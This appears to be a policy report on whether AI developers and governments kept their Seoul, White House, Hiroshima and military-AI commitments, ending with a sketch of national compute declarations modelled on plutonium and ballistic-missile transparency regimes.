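A model's capability depends on more than compute, and the Claude figures are good evidence of that. McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If a team in Bristol trained a model with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP using published methods, the model would be weaker than one Anthropic could train with the same compute.

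The team would also need training data. Companies have spent years collecting and filtering text, and they build elaborate practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A government might have better data in a few areas, such as health records or intelligence reports, but these don't replace a broad collection of good text and code.

The 40% figure depends on having engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together for three months and restart the run quickly when one fails, and AI companies pay them far more than a civil service does. The calculation also covers only the final run. It leaves out the many smaller experiments developers do first, the large runs that fail, and the chips needed afterwards to answer questions if millions of people use the model.

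A 90-day run on every Isambard-AI chip would push all its other users off the machine, and they would certainly notice. According to the University of Bristol, researchers funded by the British Heart Foundation use it to model proteins, and others use it to map air pollution, check cancer-detection apps for skin-tone bias and track cattle that may be ill. Start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme have dedicated access. El Capitan's users are mostly weapons scientists with security clearances, so a long training run there could remain secret.

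## What companies and governments did after signing

Outsiders can check whether the developers that signed the Seoul commitments published their safety frameworks before the Paris summit, as promised, but they can't easily check what a government runs on a classified supercomputer. Governments made fewer promises that are specific enough to check, though they did make some.

### How many developers published a framework

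Signatories had until 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, to publish their frameworks. About a month later, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, including a draft from xAI. Slightly fewer companies may have published by the deadline. By December 2025 xAI had replaced its draft with a full version, and METR still counted 12.

| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
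|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Partial document | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework published | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the most recent evidence, up to 3 June 2026, but covers only seven of the 20 companies. Five of the seven had frameworks, while Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none sixteen months after the deadline.

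Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. It may therefore have a framework that regulators can read but the public can't. That would be useful, but it wouldn't fulfil the promise Mistral made at Seoul to publish one.

The commitments describe what a company's published document should contain, so publishing one isn't enough to keep the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component, and gave six of them an F. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published something. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

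### Disputes over particular models

The developers also promised to assess each frontier model before release and to be open about how they do it. Critics have accused several developers of breaking these promises, usually because they released a model before publishing its safety documentation.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025. About three weeks later, it published a short model card, a document describing a model and its test results. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google had labelled the March release experimental, but this is a weak defence because anyone could use the model and the commitments have no exception for experiments.

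OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The scope of the commitments gives this argument some support, but whether a model falls within that scope then depends largely on the developer's own classification. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which it presented as the best model in the world, but it did not publish a model card until August.

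The companies may still have run their tests. The Seoul text doesn't mention model cards or set a date for publishing results, so a company could test a model thoroughly, release it and write up the results a month later. The critics are right that this defeats much of the purpose, because millions of people may be using the model by the time outsiders can read the results.

### Promises to pause

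More seriously, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges in their frameworks to pause on their own if a model came close to the limits they had set.

In version 3.0 of its policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, Anthropic replaced a promise about its own models with plans that depend partly on competitors. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. Reviewers for the index considered that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its policy, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

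Anthropic still came first in the index, including on the quality of its framework. Both judgements can be right, because the companies have made their frameworks longer and better in several respects while weakening the promise to stop, which would cost them most. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the company's internal use of its own AI.

A company that learns a test in its safety framework is useless should replace it. But a reader comparing two versions of a framework often can't tell a reasonable revision like this from a weakened commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) attributed this difficulty to missing change logs, and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification.

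Companies can now also face legal consequences for violating their frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives the Seoul promises some force they lacked in 2024, but it may also give companies a reason to promise less.

### The White House pledges

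The Seoul commitments followed eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. Apple joined the White House commitments in July 2024. Ten of these 16 companies also signed at Seoul.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and another is whether it reports its models' limitations. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, a total of 480 decisions. They agreed on 363 (76%) and settled the rest with their colleagues.

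OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, for a score of 83%. Apple satisfied four, or 13%. The average was 53%.

These scores describe what companies had published by 31 December 2024. A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. It doesn't show that a company broke a promise, because only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. Apple also had only five months to produce anything before the cutoff.

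Some high marks mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many because they don't make models that produce either. Every company got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined the same US government consortium.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. The abstract gives their average as 17%, but the results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure can be right, because eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none got full marks. Even if the other five had each met two of the three indicators, the average would have been 21%.

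Poor marks on security are hard to interpret, because describing defences in detail would help thieves. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could presumably have disclosed a bit more without much danger.

### What later assessments measured

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 published Seoul frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from standards in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

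The benchmark behind these very low scores is demanding. Airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their procedures, and nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability that a model will help someone start an epidemic. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already do. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

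The gap is largest in governance, where the best practices combined would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Technical excuses are also weakest here. Companies have long known how to run an internal audit, yet seven of the 12 scored zero for involving one.

Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company could score well by writing down good procedures and then ignoring them. The Future of Life Institute tries to measure more of what companies do. Its index assesses nine companies, including two that did not sign at Seoul, on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts grade the companies from F (0) to A (4.0), weighing the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages their grades.

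Anthropic led the July 2026 edition with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The other five scored below 1, with Mistral last at 0.33. The reviewers were especially critical of the companies' plans for controlling AI more capable than humans, and no company got better than a D+ for these.

The index is limited because it relies mostly on what companies disclose, and the institute assumes that official reports are true. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and it grades companies partly on whether they answered the survey and whether they endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably reject the statement and still be careful with its models. The index is also not fully independent of SaferAI's work, because the institute took the indicators for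 safety frameworks from SaferAI, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading.

The later assessments use different criteria from the White House study, so its 83% can't be meaningfully compared with a later score of 2.28 out of 4.3. Information remains scarce on the protection of model weights, the area that looked worst in 2024. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in this because they rarely disclose it.

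### Reporting under the Hiroshima Code

Companies that follow the G7's Hiroshima Code can report on themselves through the OECD's questionnaire. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the G7 asked the OECD in 2024 to monitor organisations "choosing to implement" the Code. The OECD launched the questionnaire in February 2025 and a simpler version 2.0 in May 2026.

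The process, which the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains, has these steps:

1. An organisation in an eligible country decides to take part.
2. It answers every question and attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge.
3. The OECD's staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has left nothing blank and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true.
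4. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organisation on its website.
5. The organisation files again within 12 months, or the OECD may remove it from the list.

The questions fall under seven themes that cover the Code's eleven actions, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Version 2.0 combines tick-boxes with written answers and separates organisations that train models from those that build applications or only use AI.

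The OECD may also remove an organisation found to have acted inconsistently with its report. OECD staff don't verify the reports, so someone else, perhaps a journalist or a disgruntled employee, would have to discover the inconsistency. The reports are still useful, because a company that makes a false public statement takes a larger risk than one that says nothing.

The OECD's public list shows that organisations filed 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026 up to 19 November. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 filed again in 2026. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations, including Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral, pledged in May 2026 to use the new version. None of those three had done so by 19 November, although Amazon and SoftBank had filed reports in 2025.

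The growth has come largely from smaller organisations, which was the aim of the new version. The 2026 list includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cohere, as well as a South Korean preparatory school that has filed twice. Meta and xAI have never filed. A rising number of reports is a poor measure of success if the purpose is to monitor the most advanced AI.

#### Public bodies on the list

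No ministry or government agency appears on the OECD's list for either year. The closest to a public body is RATP, the state-owned company that runs the Paris metro, which filed a report in 2026. RATP is more likely to use AI than to train a frontier model, so its report is mainly evidence that a state-owned organisation can complete the questionnaire without great difficulty.

The organisations that pledged to file include "CEA", presumably France's atomic energy commission, a public research body that works on AI and electronics and also designs the country's nuclear warheads. It had not filed by 19 November. If it does file, it could describe its civilian research and leave out the weapons work, and the OECD's checks would not reveal the omission.

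The OECD is inconsistent about whom the scheme is for. In its press release on version 2.0, the OECD (2026) called it the only global framework "for companies", while the announcement on its AI website a day later said "organisations". The latter is accurate because the Code invites public bodies to take part, although nearly all participants have been companies.

### The missing thresholds

Of their promises, governments most clearly failed to complete the Seoul ministers' work on thresholds for severe risk. The ministers had hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none and doesn't mention the plan.

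Governments did some related work in the meantime. The OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024. That November, the US brought together the new international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. The institutes agreed on six principles for assessing risk, including that assessments should be transparent, comprehensive and reproducible.

These principles are sensible, but they can't replace a threshold. Suppose two institutes test the same model and agree that it raises a novice's chance of making a nerve agent from 1% to 3%. The principles would help them get the same result, but they would still need a threshold to decide whether 3% is too high, which was the question the ministers had set out to answer.

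The Paris summit produced no agreed international threshold for acceptable risk, so companies have had to define their own, and they have mostly done so vaguely. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and that many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them.

The ministers had promised only to work on proposals, and nine months was a short time for 27 countries to agree on something so difficult. But the developers had the same nine months to write their frameworks, and the ministers' delay attracted much less attention than Mistral's.

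### Testing before release

The leaders' plan at Bletchley to test companies' models before and after release did not list the models, set a schedule or specify what a company had to hand over.

The omissions soon caused problems. In April 2024 Politico reported that the UK's institute had been unable to test most of the leading developers' new models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Companies objected that they might have to satisfy a different tester in every country, and that a delay of a few weeks can matter a great deal when a competitor is about to launch.

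Government access to models improved once the terms were more specific. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute that allowed it to test their models directly. The British and American institutes then tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Because of these agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two of the 16 companies in the White House study to get the point for sharing information with government.

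By 2026, outside testing had become normal at the leading companies, but its timing and independence were still doubtful. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outside tests had finished only after a period of broad internal use. A model that employees use to write code or run experiments can cause harm before any customer sees it.

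The US government has meanwhile used its powers over exports, which are stronger than a voluntary agreement. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department used these powers to order the company to suspend it within days, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

A government showed that it could stop a release, which is arguably what critics of voluntary commitments had asked for. But it acted after the public already had the model, and the Bletchley plan was meant to find problems earlier. Any testing before the launch had not settled the government's concerns.

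### Keeping score on governments

Researchers could score governments the way they have scored companies. They could use the White House study's method, which is to take each promise, decide in advance what evidence would satisfy it, and look for that evidence. Governments do respectably by this method on the promises that are specific enough to score.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| G7, October 2023: develop tools for monitoring the Hiroshima Code | Done. The OECD launched its questionnaire in February 2025 |
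| Bletchley, November 2023: support an inclusive research network on frontier safety | Partly done. Safety institutes formed a network in 2024, without China |
| Bletchley leaders' session, November 2023: invest in public testing | Done in the UK and the US |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024: work on severe-risk thresholds, with proposals hoped for before Paris | Some related work, but no proposals in the Paris statement |
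| Paris, February 2025: start a UN dialogue on AI governance | Done. The UN General Assembly set its terms in August 2025 |

The OECD's AI Index assesses how far countries have put the OECD's own Recommendation on AI into practice. It shows that an international organisation can compare governments on AI without causing a diplomatic crisis. But the Recommendation is separate from the summit texts, so a good result in the index wouldn't show that a country had kept the commitments it made at Bletchley or Seoul.

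A scorecard of governments' summit promises would be useful, if only because ministers might have finished the thresholds if they had expected a public grade. But it would omit most of what the company assessments try to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI lose marks for testing a model too late or weakening a promise to stop, but no promise in the table would lower a government's score for doing the same.

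The existing scores for companies also reflect some government conduct. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute added an indicator for military use of AI to its index. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the US campaign against Iran. When asked about Anthropic's possible role in one such strike, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the system had been used. People in the US military did know, but the index does not grade the military.

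## What states have promised about their own programmes in other agreements

On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Declaration came out, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in which governments made promises about their own military AI. More states joined within days, according to a 2023 legal commentary of the same title from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. The UK, France, Germany and Japan were among the early endorsers. That same week, all four also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which contains no commitments about governments' own conduct.

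### The Political Declaration on military AI

The US drafted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and first presented it in The Hague in February 2023. It is a non-binding text. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces the final version, which contains ten measures for states:

1. Make sure that their armed forces adopt the principles in the declaration.
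2. Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of military AI within international law.
3. Have senior officials oversee AI with serious consequences, including weapons.
4. Reduce unintended bias.
5. Make sure that staff take appropriate care when developing and using AI.
6. Build AI with methods, data and documentation that their own defence staff can audit.
7. Train users to understand a system's limits and not to trust it too readily.
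8. Give each system explicit, well-defined uses.
9. Test each system's safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life.
10. Add safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

Each measure in the declaration is worded as something states "should" do, the same verb the G7 used for developers in the Hiroshima Code. But the endorsing states also wrote that they "will" carry out the measures "when developing, deploying, or using military AI capabilities". A government whose armed forces don't already follow these measures would have to change how it handles its own AI. AGORA classes the declaration as applying primarily to government, whereas it classes the Seoul commitments as applying primarily to companies.

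The declaration covers development and use but not compute. It also suits narrow systems better than frontier models, because states promised to test systems "within their well-defined uses". That works for software that finds tanks in drone footage. But a general-purpose model might both draft orders and write code, and testing it on those tasks wouldn't show whether it could also help someone make a nerve agent. The developers at Seoul promised to look for dangerous abilities like this one, whatever the model's intended use.

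The states set no threshold at which they would stop developing a system. They promised to "release appropriate information" about how they were carrying out the measures, but did not say in what form or by when. The only auditors they mentioned were their own defence personnel. Outsiders might therefore be unable to tell whether a military laboratory was following the declaration.

The declaration had 54 endorsers by March 2024. That month, 161 participants from 60 countries met and planned three working groups, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin. By the end of the year, the declaration had 58 endorsers, not including China or Russia.

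The declaration's status is now doubtful. No endorser appears to have withdrawn, but it depended heavily on American diplomacy, and the US declined to endorse a text on the same subject in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

### The conferences on military AI

The A Coruña meeting was the third conference on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started separately from the AI summits. Each conference produced a non-binding text.

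| Conference | Text | Endorsing states | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Support for the third text grew after the conference, as it did for the New Delhi Declaration. Dawn reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 later that month, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including the UK, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Pakistan.

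Even 45 is well below the total for either earlier text. RSIS points out that this was also the first REAIM text that neither the US nor China supported, and doubts whether there will be a fourth conference.

The three REAIM texts cover military AI in general terms, from development to use. The 20 principles from A Coruña include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. None of the texts has a provision for states to limit or report their compute.

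### Nuclear decisions and autonomous weapons

The US and China made a much narrower promise in November 2024. According to both governments' accounts of their meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The sentence on nuclear weapons applies to a state's own conduct, since a government that let software order a nuclear strike would be breaking it. But it covers only the decision itself. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president with ten minutes to respond ordered a strike, the government would still have kept its promise, because a human made the decision.

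Since 2022, American policy has been to keep a human involved in actions critical to informing, as well as executing, a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. The February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy had a similar clause for all endorsing states, but the US removed it before publishing the final version that November.

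Governments may take on broader duties after a UN arms conference in Geneva, where on 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. So far the states have promised only to cooperate on negotiating rules. If they finish, the rules will apply to weapons that states themselves build and use.

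| Text | Development | Use | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| REAIM texts, 2023–2026 | In general terms | Yes | No |
| US and Chinese statements, November 2024 | A call for prudence | Yes, for one decision | No |
| Geneva decision, November 2026 | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not part of the announced subject |

Governments have made similar promises about hacking tools. In April 2025, states in an initiative led by the UK and France, hosts of the first and third AI summits, agreed a voluntary code on commercial software for breaking into phones and computers. The code, *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025), covers how states buy and use these tools, among other subjects.

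None of these texts requires states to make *stock declarations*, which are regular statements of how much of a sensitive material or capability they hold. The best examples come from arms control.

### The plutonium guidelines

Plutonium forms in nuclear reactors. Some countries separate it from used fuel to use in new fuel, but separated plutonium can also be used in a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one.

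In late 1997, Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the UK and the US wrote to the IAEA about how they would manage their civil plutonium. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998), better known as INFCIRC/549, contains their letters and the guidelines they attached. Each government described the guidelines, which aren't a treaty, as policies it had "decided to adopt".

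Most of the guidelines concern each state's own conduct or the material it controls. Each government promised, for instance, to store more than 15 grams of separated plutonium only at certain kinds of plant or at sites it had authorised. It also promised to ask for formal assurances of peaceful use before sending more than 50 grams in a year to a country without nuclear weapons.

The states also promised to keep accounts:

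1. Divide each facility into areas and measure the plutonium that enters and leaves each one.
2. Keep a running total on paper, so that anyone with access to the books can work out how much should be there.
3. Measure from time to time how much is physically there.
4. Compare the two figures, allowing for measurement error, and record any corrections.

These accounts allow each government to publish a one-page form every year with its national totals and those of the year before. The ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, published the country's latest form in *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom*. "Unirradiated" here means the plutonium has not been back in a reactor since it was separated.

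| Entry on the form | UK, end of 2024 (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| In stores at reprocessing plants | 137.5 |
| In manufacture or in unfinished products | 0.4 |
| In unused fuel or other finished products | 2.0 |
| Held elsewhere | 1.0 |
| **Total in the UK** | **140.9** |
| Part of the total that belongs to foreign bodies | 24.1 |
| Held in other countries and not in the total | 0 |
| Part of the total in international shipment | 0 |

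The ownership entries let readers check one country's form against another's. Japan sends used fuel abroad for reprocessing, and *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), by IPFM, an independent group of nuclear experts, puts Japan's plutonium in the UK at 21.7 tonnes. This is consistent with the British form, which lists 24.1 tonnes of foreign plutonium. A Japanese figure above 24.1 tonnes would have meant that at least one of the two forms was wrong.

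Readers can also follow movements. A year later, Japan's holdings at home had risen by about 1.3 tonnes and its holdings overseas had fallen by about the same amount, according to JAIF, a Japanese industry body. A shipment of new fuel from France accounted for the change.

| State | Separated civil plutonium reported for the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| UK | 140.9 tonnes, of which 24.1 tonnes foreign-owned |
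| France | 113.7 tonnes, of which 14.45 tonnes foreign-owned |
| Russia | 66.1 tonnes |
| US | 49.4 tonnes |
| Japan | 8.6 tonnes at home and 35.8 tonnes abroad |
| Belgium | Less than 50 kilograms |
| Switzerland | Less than 2 kilograms |
| Germany | None in the country |
| China | No report; 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016 |

The plutonium totals about 379 tonnes when counted by location, so that Japan's stock abroad is included only once. IPFM reports that 146 tonnes of this are under international safeguards, which means IAEA or European inspectors check them. Readers largely have to trust the reporting governments for the rest.

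The form is also too coarse to reveal a small theft or diversion, because governments round to the nearest 100 kilograms. A figure can be off by up to 50 kilograms, enough for about six bombs by the IAEA's measure. The declarations are better at showing whether a country is building up a stock it has no obvious civil use for.

#### The limit to civil plutonium

The guidelines apply to plutonium in peaceful activities and to military plutonium that a government has declared it no longer needs for defence. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world had about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, so the nine states' forms cover roughly two thirds of it. The remaining third includes the plutonium in nuclear weapons, because the guidelines exclude active weapons programmes.

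Each government decides when its military plutonium becomes surplus. The US form for civil plutonium includes 44.8 tonnes "held elsewhere", and IPFM says most of this is probably still in weapon components. The US included it because it had promised not to use it in weapons again. Under the narrower rule in their letters, China and Russia report surplus military plutonium only after transferring it to peaceful use.

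#### States that stopped or missed a year

China last declared its stock of civilian plutonium in September 2017, for the end of 2016, and by March 2026 it had missed eight annual declarations in a row. The 40.9 kilograms it last reported were tiny beside the British or French stock, but China is building plants that could separate far more than that every year.

The US has missed reports too. It did not submit one for 2023, according to IPFM, and the full list in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* has no US entry for the end of 2019. Unlike China, the US resumed reporting each time.

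The guidelines provide for no penalty, or even an official reminder, when a state misses a year. Outsiders can notice a gap because the IAEA posts the declarations online, although it can be slow to do so. For nine months the UK appeared to have stopped reporting because, according to IPFM's *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025), it sent its 2023 figures in September 2024 but the IAEA did not post them until the following June.

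Seven of the nine states have reported regularly for more than 25 years, although the guidelines do not legally require it. Germany, France and the UK also report figures for highly enriched uranium, the other main material for bombs, which the guidelines do not cover.

### The Hague Code of Conduct on missiles

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (the Hague Code) dates from 2002. It covers what the plutonium guidelines leave out, military programmes, but asks states for much less detail. According to the text in the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Key documents about the HCoC*, subscribing states promise to:

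- publish to one another, each year, an outline of their policies on ballistic missiles and space rockets
- report how many missiles and rockets they launched in the previous year, and of what general class
- give notice before each launch or test flight, including the class of missile, the planned time, the launch area and the direction

They also resolve to show "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce their holdings "where possible". This wording sets no numerical limits, and a state can interpret "possible" to suit its plans. No government at the AI summits made a comparable promise about its own models.

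The Code's effect on arsenals is hard to establish. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted at least 27 states with ballistic missiles in 2022, down from 34 when the Code began, though the number of missile types in service had grown significantly. States may have given up missiles for other reasons. Libya, for example, joined the Code after abandoning its programmes for weapons of mass destruction in 2003.

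A state doesn't have to declare how many missiles it owns, so it could double its arsenal, launch nothing and truthfully report no launches. The transparency measures also don't limit how missiles are used in war. Russia is a subscriber, and at the subscribers' meeting in May 2026 the EU condemned its missile strikes on Ukraine, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026).

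#### Members, absentees and missing declarations

The Hague Code of Conduct (HCoC) started with 93 subscribing states and now has 145, about three quarters of the world's countries. Héau and Maitre's *About the HCoC* describes it as the only multilateral instrument that deals with the means of delivering weapons of mass destruction. The membership figure slightly overstates the Code's reach, because most of the 145 have no ballistic missiles to declare.

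The states that have not subscribed to the Code matter more, and they include China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which all have ballistic missiles. Egypt has not subscribed either, and has said it will stay out for as long as Israel does. Few states actively oppose the Code, however. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution supporting it by 167 votes to two, with nine abstentions.

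Some subscribers don't submit their yearly declarations. Héau and Maitre write that the submission rate remains low across Africa, even though a state without missiles or rockets can use a standard form to report that it has nothing to declare. Attendance at the yearly meetings has also been modest. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, records 67 delegations in 2014 and 63 in 2015, about half the subscribers at the time.

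The public can't work out the reporting rate because states post their declarations on a website that only subscribers can open. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, a binding treaty, gives states 90 days after the end of the year to declare certain chemicals and plants, and OPCW (2026), the organisation that enforces the ban, published the names of the 72 states that met the deadline of 31 March 2026. A non-binding text could also have a deadline and a public list of the states that met it.

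#### Notice of launches

SIPRI notes that the Code has no mechanism for verifying declarations or launch notices. But a missile launch is hard to hide because early-warning satellites can detect the heat of the engines. Governments with such satellites can compare what they detect with the notices they receive.

A Chinese missile test in July 2026 showed the value of clear rules. China warned several countries before launching the missile from a submarine into the Pacific, but the US State Department complained that the warning it received came only a few hours ahead and contained too little detail. The following month, the US and forty other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). China's ambassador rejected the statement as "political" and criticised American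 practice.

The Code would not have settled the argument even if China had belonged to it, because it sets no deadline for notices and does not firmly define which missiles require one. It also leaves out cruise missiles and drones, which participants at a February 2026 workshop discussed as new challenges, according to VCDNP's *Workshop Highlights the Evolving Role of HCoC for Global Security* (2026). An agreement about computer hardware would probably go out of date even faster.

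### What carries over to compute

Transparency promises for new technologies are already under discussion at the UN. In *Annual meeting of subscribing States to the Hague Code of Conduct* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the subscribers that advisers to the Secretary-General were looking for opportunities to develop new measures, "including in the area of new and emerging technologies", but she did not mention compute.

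The plutonium form is the better model for counting computers. It separates location from ownership, gives the previous year's figure and fits on one page. The Hague Code is also useful because it includes military programmes in outline and provides for notice of important events.

But chips differ from plutonium in ways that affect every entry on such a form.

Chips become outdated quickly, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands of years, and the British plutonium total was the same at the end of 2024 as a year before. Suppose a state starts the year with 20,000 chips, retires 6,000 of them and buys 15,000 new ones that are twice as fast. It ends the year with 29,000 chips, an increase of 45%, but their combined speed equals that of 44,000 old chips, an increase of 120%. The form would need to include both the number of chips and their combined speed.

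Owners can install AI chips quickly. In 2024 xAI set up a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months. A state that reported every December could build a cluster of that size in spring and train a model on it over the summer, before its next report was due.

Unlike a kilogram of plutonium, which can be in only one place at a time, a data centre can serve several users at once, such as a hospital and an air force. A government can also use a machine on another continent without owning any part of it.

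A compute declaration could tolerate larger errors than a plutonium declaration, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. A few kilograms of plutonium make a bomb, so a state has to control it by the gram. Chips are also easier to count, since they come in whole numbers and carry serial numbers, whereas plutonium passes through pipes and tanks where every measurement has an error.

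In a compute declaration, states could count their hardware at least as accurately as they count plutonium. But readers could infer less from the count about what a state could do with that hardware, and those inferences would go out of date sooner.

### A sketch of a compute declaration

A state's yearly compute declaration might have the ten entries below. "Outsiders" means other governments, researchers and journalists without access to the state's buildings or secret records.

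| Entry | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Location, owner and operator of each large site | Usually for very large sites, less reliably for small ones |
| 2. Number and model of chips | Largely, with suppliers' sales records |
| 3. Total speed in 16-bit calculations | Yes, by calculation from entry 2 |
| 4. Maximum electrical power | Roughly, from grid connections and cooling equipment |
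| 5. Chips bought, retired and passed on during the year | Partly, by comparison with suppliers and buyers |
| 6. Capacity rented from companies or other states | Only if the owners report it too |
| 7. Capacity lent or rented to others | Only if the users report it too |
| 8. Shares of use for civil, military and intelligence work | No |
| 9. Largest training run of the year, in total FLOP | Only whether the figure is physically possible |
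| 10. Total classified capacity, as a rounded figure | No |

The form would need a minimum for reporting, just as the plutonium guidelines exempt gram quantities and sensors in instruments. A thousand chips might be reasonable. The minimum should apply to the state's total rather than to each site, or a government could avoid reporting by spreading its chips over many small buildings. States below the minimum could send a standard form stating that they have nothing to declare, as they can under the Hague Code.

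#### Hardware and power

Isambard-AI would be easy to declare, since its specifications are already public. The UK would report 5,448 chips, about 5.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and a power limit of 5 megawatts.

An outsider could check these entries against each other. Five megawatts divided by 5,448 chips is about 920 watts per chip, which is plausible for a modern chip and its share of the networking and cooling. If a state declared 5,448 chips at a site with a 50-megawatt connection, the result would be more than 9,000 watts per chip. Other governments could then ask whether the site has spare capacity for future machines or contains ten times as many chips as the state declared.

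Suppliers' records would be the best check on the number of chips, because very few companies design the most advanced ones. If the state in the earlier example said it bought 15,000 chips but the manufacturer's records showed 25,000 delivered to its agencies, the difference would be as obvious as Japanese plutonium that appeared on Japan's form but not on Britain's.

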